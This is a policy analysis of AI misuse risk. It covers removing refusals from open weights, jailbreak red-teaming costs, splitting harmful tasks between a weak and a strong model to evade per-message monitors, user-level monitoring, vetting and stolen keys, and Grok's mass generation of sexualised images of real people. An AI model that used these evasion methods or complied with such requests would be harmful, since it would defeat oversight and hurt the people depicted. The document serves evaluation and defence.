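Cybersecurity training barely improved the model. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk detection.

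Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI considered this finding when deciding to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because an attacker could fine-tune those models too. But the researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

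The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. If they are right, a much poorer attacker could have got most of the benefit by doing just those two things, although the study didn't estimate the cost of each component separately. The cybersecurity result may already be out of date. Kimi K3 carried out long attacks in 2026 without any tampering, and a model with fewer general weaknesses might gain more from specialised training.

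### What METR's review changed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and published its account in October 2025. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent.

Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated performance and retested all the models. It also added the protocols with planted errors to the training data, and reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, which helps readers distinguish refusals from a lack of ability.

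METR also asked OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed for attackers with few resources. The published paper instead describes an attacker with a seven-figure budget. METR counted the request as met, but readers still can't tell what OpenAI expects of an attacker with $5,000.

OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent request, for clear criteria for "High" capability. Its safety policy defines "High" in biology as giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to the limit. OpenAI also adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests. It says it adopted nine of the 17 suggestions overall, but METR's table adds up to eight.

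METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, but says it did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed might do. As an example of what the review did not cover, METR describes a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights.

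### Hardware as a barrier

The largest models are harder to tamper with because their weights must fit into the memory of the chips that run them, and training takes even more memory. Llama 3.1 405B occupies about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips typically has 640. Dombrowski and colleagues could not remove the model's safeguards with their usual software on such a server, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy that used one byte per parameter. They expect better support for compressed models could extend the method to models with more than a trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so it would need at least three of these servers even at half a byte per parameter.

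Renting makes this affordable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $4 an hour for one H100. At that rate, a server with eight costs about $770 a day. Experience in using several servers together on one model may be harder to obtain. Tse and colleagues argue that these demands concentrate the risk from the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors. That is plausible for actors who want to add skills to a model, but once one capable team removes a model's refusals and shares the result, others don't need to repeat the work.

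### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so an attacker has less to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main dataset. Models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about such threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated subjects. Even the more elaborate version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

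The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Each step processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after the main training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly defeated one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

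However, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps costs only about $50. They treat that many steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost knowledge. The bigger obstacle is finding the text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of biology papers, but an attacker would have to assemble one and know what belongs in it. An attacker therefore needs more knowledge of the subject to undo filtering than to remove refusals, which requires almost none.

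That obstacle is smaller when the missing data is easy to obtain, as it often is for protein language models. These models learn patterns in protein sequences and can predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models without viral proteins and found that filtering worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Undoing the filter also took more computing power in larger models. Even so, undoing it in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost at most about $80 once the researchers had the missing sequences.

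*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering and trained models to suppress unwanted knowledge while they were still learning everything else. It used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, the cost would rise to about $1,000. A small group with some money could still afford that, but might not be able to collect enough relevant text.

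Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues find that it can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but has worked less well for narrow topics and for behaviours such as toxicity. It may be unsuitable for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a generally comparable model whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way.

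Search can give a model information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given the paper abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking, a further defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the supplied text.

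The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could read the source without the model, which limits the uplift. They also designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mainly shows that filtered models can still answer questions from a text they are given. It doesn't measure how much a model helps with finding the right papers and combining them into a plan, tasks for which a novice might need it more.

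### The direct attacker

| Job | What it takes | Approximate cost | Who could do it, in Tse and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals, up to about 70 billion parameters | Public tools and at most a few dozen examples | Under $200 | A skilled developer |
| Removing refusals from the largest models | The same, plus several servers or a compressed copy | About $770 a day per rented server | A professional team, perhaps a skilled developer |
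| Restoring filtered knowledge | A large collection of text or sequences on the subject | $50 to $80 for the small models tested | A skilled developer who knows the subject or has an expert's help |
| Adding new skill | Specialised data and reinforcement learning | At least $1 million, as OpenAI assumed | A professional team or well-resourced actor |

Until someone shares an altered copy, the most likely direct attacker on an open-weight model is a person or small team with practical machine learning experience and a modest budget. In Zhang's taxonomy, this attacker is in the fourth tier for AI skill but possibly the lowest for money and organisation. The attacker doesn't need to know any biology to remove the refusals from a model that can answer questions about it.

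Few of the people evaluators worry about most fit this description. The man with no laboratory training would need software or an AI coding assistant to do nearly all the work. Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher could judge which papers would restore the knowledge filtered out of a model, but has used only consumer apps. The five-person criminal group comes closest, because its members already use AI systems fairly well and have enough money to rent the servers or pay someone who can alter the weights.

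## Who can get dangerous help through an API, and does vetting change that?

Most of the people evaluators worry about could not easily alter a model's weights, but any of them could try to misuse a hosted model. Through an API, they can automate their attempts, connect their own tools and feed the model's answers into other programs. Even a beginner could set this up with an AI coding assistant. Their success depends partly on what the provider notices.

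### What the provider can see and stop

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these controls in detail. Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns hacking or biological and chemical threats. If so, a slower model compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks answers that are too risky. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra as it writes, and can pause an answer partway through to run another check.

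OpenAI monitors accounts as well as messages. An account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits together may be watched more closely, lose some capabilities or get banned. OpenAI can also switch a risky account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses most of the security work it normally allows that could help both attackers and defenders (dual-use work). Two people who send the same request may get different answers. A tester with a new account measures how much help a new user can get, which may be more than someone misusing the model can get after many suspicious requests.

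API traffic can be harder to interpret than app traffic because a company that builds a product on the model sends its users' requests through its own account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but this only helps if the company uses the identifiers honestly.

Some API requests also lack a lasting conversation identifier. A separate OpenAI monitor, which looks for cases where the model acts outside its user's instructions, still checks these requests but can't link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. Someone who spreads a harmful plan over many separate requests may benefit from the same gap, although OpenAI can still see which account sent them.

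### How long experts need to get past the safeguards

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks models as a misuser might and measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The red team got the first to help with biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak for the second. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

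Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. Davies, who leads the red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

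The 2026 results for cybersecurity are similar. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the July launch, some within hours.

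An ordinary attacker would probably need much longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. AISI expects this of novices, but has not measured it. The AISI team combined experience in attacking AI systems with expertise in biosecurity. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that testers could attack others separately.

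Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for jailbreaks, let a wider range of people test models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a public bounty for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. The company 10a Labs also spent 20 hours trying and failing to get an older model with Fable's safeguards to create ransomware.

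Yet the US government acted on the Amazon researchers' bypass only three days after Fable 5's public release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, though Anthropic denied it was real. The bounties are good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but weaker evidence about narrow bypasses, which may be all someone needs to get help with one task.

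For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a jailbreak. It built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to find, and one limited to cybersecurity cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

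The GPT-5.6 result and AISI's seem to conflict, but both are consistent with a model that resists an amateur with a script but not a well-informed expert team. AISI's experts had inside information and could invent attacks, while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known ones. OpenAI may also have fixed the weaknesses that AISI reported before FAR.AI ran its tests. FAR.AI's prices assume a low-effort attacker, and with expert help it found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. An amateur can also switch to a service with weaker safeguards. If Grok is capable enough for the task, Fable's stronger safeguards don't reduce that person's chances much.

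OpenAI reports better results for Astra. Four private organisations tested it with feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of that work used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, and the searches used Astra's hidden reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies. The searches show that Astra had weaknesses, but they are less good evidence that an ordinary API user would have found them, because few outsiders could match that effort.

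### Fine-tuning through an API

A few years ago, an attacker with an API account could fine-tune a hosted model to remove its safeguards instead of searching for a jailbreak. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API, using ten harmful examples and spending less than 20 cents.

Fewer people can now use this method, because OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Other providers still offer it. AISI warns that fine-tuning APIs may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Screening the training files for harmful examples isn't enough, because even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

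When a provider offers fine-tuning, the relevant attacker is a customer who can prepare a small dataset and get it past the provider's checks. Attackers with that skill could also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without a provider monitoring them, so the hosted service helps them most when its models are much more capable than open-weight ones.

### Splitting a task between two models

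An attacker can also use an open-weight model and a hosted model together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who have a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that has them. The weak model complies with any request but lacks the knowledge to complete the task, so it breaks the task into harmless-looking questions, sends them to the strong model and combines the answers.

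People who misuse AI already do something similar by hand. Before a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, neither of which would look like a request for help with a bomb.

Brown and colleagues define the misuse rate, r, as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes correctly. For a set of tasks T, the uplift from the strong model is then:

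Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the rate when the attacker uses the strong model, and r_weak is the rate with the weak model alone. To measure the difference, the researchers needed questions that the weak model would get wrong, the strong model would refuse, and a strong model without safeguards could answer. They generated 4,800 candidates from existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and 50 biology questions passed every filter.

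They then tried several attacks, each with up to twelve calls to the strong model per question. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four ordinary jailbreaks | Task split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

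The last column gives the results after the researchers trained the weak model, using only harmless examples, to divide questions better. Splitting helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted ordinary jailbreaks well. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions directly, a jailbreak worked better than splitting. When a model did not refuse, splitting the question lowered its accuracy, so the benefit came from avoiding refusals and not from giving the model smaller problems.

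The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift because refusals count as wrong answers, whereas an attacker could guess and score about 25% on questions with four options. The weak model alone scored about the same as guessing, so GPT-5's uplift by the researchers' definition would be closer to 25 percentage points. Fifty multiple-choice questions also can't show whether an attacker could assemble a working plan from fragments, which takes more judgement than choosing an answer.

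Split tasks are hard to detect one message at a time. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of a split task. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the pieces.

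The researchers therefore propose monitoring everything a user sends. Their system saves up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, including old ones, and a language model reads them together to decide whether the user is dangerous. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. A simpler system that kept only the latest prompts failed when the attacker sent enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out. Saving the most suspicious prompts weakened this attack, but sending many harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

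False alarms matter because misusers are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 customers are planning an attack, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 5,000 innocent customers. A provider could not ban everyone flagged, but it could refuse more of their requests or review them more closely, as OpenAI does with accounts it considers risky. OpenAI also says it plans for users who split harmful work across sessions and accounts, and it now monitors more of what high-risk users do.

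The defence also depends on linking all of an attacker's requests to one person. An attacker with ten accounts can send a tenth of the task through each. Opening ten accounts takes persistence and perhaps money, but little skill in AI or biology.

### Who the detected misusers are

Providers can check their assumptions about who misuses their models against the accounts they ban. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

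They added these parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. For example, a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit has no harmful intent but still deserves attention. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is rather than how likely the attack was to succeed.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so it explained about 8% of the variation. The number of attack methods an account used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network), but they averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

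Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. Risk scores were also similar across accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools. This is evidence against assuming that API users pose a much more serious threat than app users. It doesn't show that each interface attracts the same number of attackers, or that attackers succeed equally often through each.

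The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this partly to low- and mid-skill users who had begun using Claude inside networks they had already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

A larger problem is that the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and banned, and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It would exclude a careful attacker who split up tasks, rotated accounts or moved to a downloaded model. Such attackers are probably more skilled than average. If they also do the most dangerous work, the true link between skill and risk is stronger than 0.28.

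CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the main cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. An operator whose methods resembled those of Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 government and defence organisations. Two Chinese undergraduates ran automated searches for software flaws, and one search found more than a dozen potential zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group collected over 2,100 cloud access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone activist attacked European political parties.

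Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It argues that a year earlier, each of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people. Evaluators therefore take a risk if they assume that novices can carry out only simple attacks. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. They show what a few small groups managed to do, while the 832 accounts are better evidence of what detected attackers usually do.

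### What vetting changes

Providers can also vet users before giving them access. The main vetting schemes differ in what they check and what they give approved users.

| Scheme | Who gets in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected partners that secure software | Early access to Mythos models |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply successfully | The model behind Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards |
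| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Organisations that qualify and individuals who verify their identity | More help with security work, through a setting called Daybreak Blue |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Life-science organisations that pass a review | Some biology answers that OpenAI withholds from others |
| First stage of GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Selected security partners | Access before the public release |

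Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) keeps the earlier split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos. The difference in what users can do may be large. When Fable 5's classifiers detected cybersecurity work, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable performed about as well as Opus on cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 scored far higher. An evaluator who tested only Fable would have learned little about what an approved Mythos user could do.

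OpenAI has measured how vetting changes the help Astra gives. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remained with Daybreak Blue. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test, and OpenAI still monitors approved users.

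These figures describe one model with two groups of users to evaluate. The test for standard users is whether they can get past the safeguards to an exploit. Approved users can get the exploit by asking, so the question is whether any would misuse it. Approved users who turn malicious are also likely to be more dangerous, because they tend to have security training, good equipment and legitimate access to important systems.

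Vetting excludes some worrying people better than others. The man with no laboratory training belongs to no life-science organisation and would not qualify for OpenAI's biology programme. The radicalised graduate researcher might get in through a university laboratory, since the programme reviews the organisation and its intended use. An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, but it may still discourage misuse because a verified user is easier to trace.

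Approving one organisation can also give many people access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about a dozen partners and soon added about 40 more. By June it included 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). If each organisation gave access to 100 employees, 15,000 people could use the model, and Anthropic would have to rely on their employers to vet most of them.

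Outsiders know little about some of these groups. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reported that the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so it is hard for others to judge whether its tests represent them. Narrow access also hinders defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's safeguards would initially obstruct more legitimate security work than intended.

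Vetting limited who could use GLM-5.3 only until Z.ai published the weights. Tse and colleagues also list longer-term options for models with moderate risks, such as offering them through an API while the developer decides whether to publish the weights, or limiting downloads to approved users. Limiting downloads would exclude casual users at first, but any approved user could pass on a copy.

### Stolen keys, resold accounts and insiders

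Software identifies itself to an API with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account, so a thief with a vetted organisation's key could get the same access as its staff without passing an identity check. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys, though CyberScoop doesn't report that they came from vetted accounts.

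In the spring of 2026, outsiders in a Discord group got into Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing partners. They guessed its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and used a contractor's access. This took some ingenuity and a helpful or careless insider, but no advanced hacking.

Theft also makes it harder to monitor a user's whole stream of requests. Brown and colleagues' attackers had to invent harmless questions to hide the harmful ones, but a thief who shares a busy company's key can hide among the company's thousands of harmless requests. A sudden change in the account's behaviour or an unexpected bill might reveal the theft. OpenAI plans for the theft of trusted accounts and requires individuals to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

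Fraudulent accounts are a problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 of them to collect Claude's answers as training material for Alibaba's own models. At the peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude, or about 850 per account. The operators weren't trying to build weapons, but a group that can run thousands of accounts could also divide a harmful task among them. Vetting should make this much harder, since each false identity would have to pass a check.

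When access is resold, the provider may not know the real user exists. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and submitted surveillance footage of a person. If the accusation is right, some people used Claude without knowing it or having an Anthropic account, and no check on the account holder would have identified them.

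Insiders are the hardest to stop because they have already passed the check, and their harmful requests can look like their normal work. A security tester may ask Astra to write an exploit for a client's server or for a former employer's. The two requests could be identical, and whether either is legitimate depends on a contract that OpenAI may never see. OpenAI's monitors can look for unusual targets or activity outside the approved purpose, but they can't confirm that the target's owner gave permission.

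These cases suggest that when a model is restricted to vetted users, evaluators should also test what people the provider didn't approve could do with it, though the cases don't show how often vetted access leaks. One such person is a moderately skilled attacker with a stolen key, who can use the model until somebody notices and the provider cancels the key. The time it usually takes to detect a theft would therefore be a sensible time limit for the test.

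## Whom must an evaluation of a consumer app represent?

Unlike the attackers described so far, most users of a consumer app are not trying to get dangerous help, and when something goes wrong, the person harmed is often the user. Tiers of skill and money are of little use for describing these users. Their age, their state of mind, how long they have been talking to the model and how much they trust it matter more.

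In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. A group that large includes many children and many people in crisis, and few of its members could set up a model themselves.

Some users of consumer apps bring out dangerous behaviour without meaning to. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI gives the example of a frightened user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A filter for weapons or hacking would not catch this message, and the dangerous answer is one that agrees with the user. Other users mean harm but lack skill, so they may find a button in the app that does the work for them or paste in a jailbreak prompt that somebody else wrote.

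The same people also use products that other companies build on an API, such as companion chatbots. An evaluator therefore has to ask both how the developer provides the model and who will use the finished product.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated how often users' chats show signs of three kinds of distress. The headcounts below apply its percentages to Altman's 800 million.

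| Signs in the chats | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one kind of sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

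These estimates are rough. As in the search for misusers, false alarms matter because real cases are rare, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, it would roughly double the first headcount unless OpenAI corrected for the error. The detector will also miss people who hide their distress. OpenAI warned that the figures could change significantly as its methods and users changed, and they are now more than a year old. They also count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse.

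### Why a few thousand prompts can miss them

Suppose an evaluator draws n messages at random from the app's traffic, and a share p of all messages show a certain kind of distress. The chance that the sample contains no such message is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, so a sample of 3,000 messages would have a 74% chance of containing none. Suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05%, so the chance would be 22%, and the average sample would contain one or two such messages.

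The evaluator also needs to see the model answer such a message badly. If the model mishandled 5% of the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a bad answer would occur about once in 40,000 messages of all kinds. A sample of 3,000 would have only a 7% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 120,000 messages. Yet if 5% of the 1.2 million people in the table's second row got a bad answer, that would be 60,000 people a week.

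A hand-written test suite can fail more simply, by leaving out a topic. Questions about pathogens and malware will not show how a model treats a suicidal teenager, however many there are.

Testing distress separately solves much of this problem. The number of people who get a bad answer in a week is roughly:

people affected = N × p × f

Here N is the number of weekly users, p is now the share of users in distress, and f is the share of those users who get a bad answer. The provider can estimate N and p from traffic, and f from a test that uses only conversations with distressed users. This needs far fewer conversations, but a model that passes 1,000 out of 1,000 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 3,600 of 1.2 million distressed users would get a bad answer each week.

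This calculation works only if the test conversations resemble real ones. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its models did not yet handle well, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests therefore can't supply f, but they are good for comparing two models, because easy cases would give both nearly perfect scores.

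Long conversations add another source of error. If a model answers safely 99.9% of the time and its failures are independent, a user who receives 200 answers has an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. But the failures may well not be independent. A model that has already agreed with a delusion fifty times may be more likely to agree again, and a test that uses single prompts would miss that.

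### Grok and the one-step request

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on xAI's social network, X. From 29 December 2025, users could have it alter photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. They could send a picture of a stranger and ask Grok in a few words to undress her or put her in a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

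In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to find women and the other sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

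The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children. It scaled up the results from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok generated over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% of the sample counted as sexualised. The broad definition included people in swimwear or underwear, and CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the images, so the total is not a count of victims.

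The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 overall, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Such images made up 0.5% of the sample, so a tester who checked 100 randomly chosen images would have had a 60% chance of finding none.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, X said it would block everyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous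 Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. The British regulator Ofcom opened its case on 12 January to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, and had protected its users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October. Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Whether Ofcom could investigate the use of the same model could therefore depend on where a person used it.

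The European Commission is investigating too, under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

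Before Grok could make such images, people could make them with downloadable image models, or on websites if they didn't want to run a model. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X went much further than Grok. An evaluator who compared Grok only with what existing tools could produce would have found little marginal risk.

With Grok, more people could and did use the ability. They didn't need to find a tool, install anything or write a careful prompt, and the victim's photograph was often a few posts away. Conger and colleagues cite MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, because videos take more work than still images and nobody knows how many images people made privately with downloaded models. But the gap is so large that ease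 of use and publicity probably explain much of it, though Musk's post makes it hard to separate their effects. The fall after 8 January suggests that even a small obstacle such as a subscription deterred many people, but public outrage may also have contributed.

For a feature like this, an evaluator should estimate how many people will try it and how often it will comply. Expert red-teaming adds little when the model complies with the simplest version of the request.

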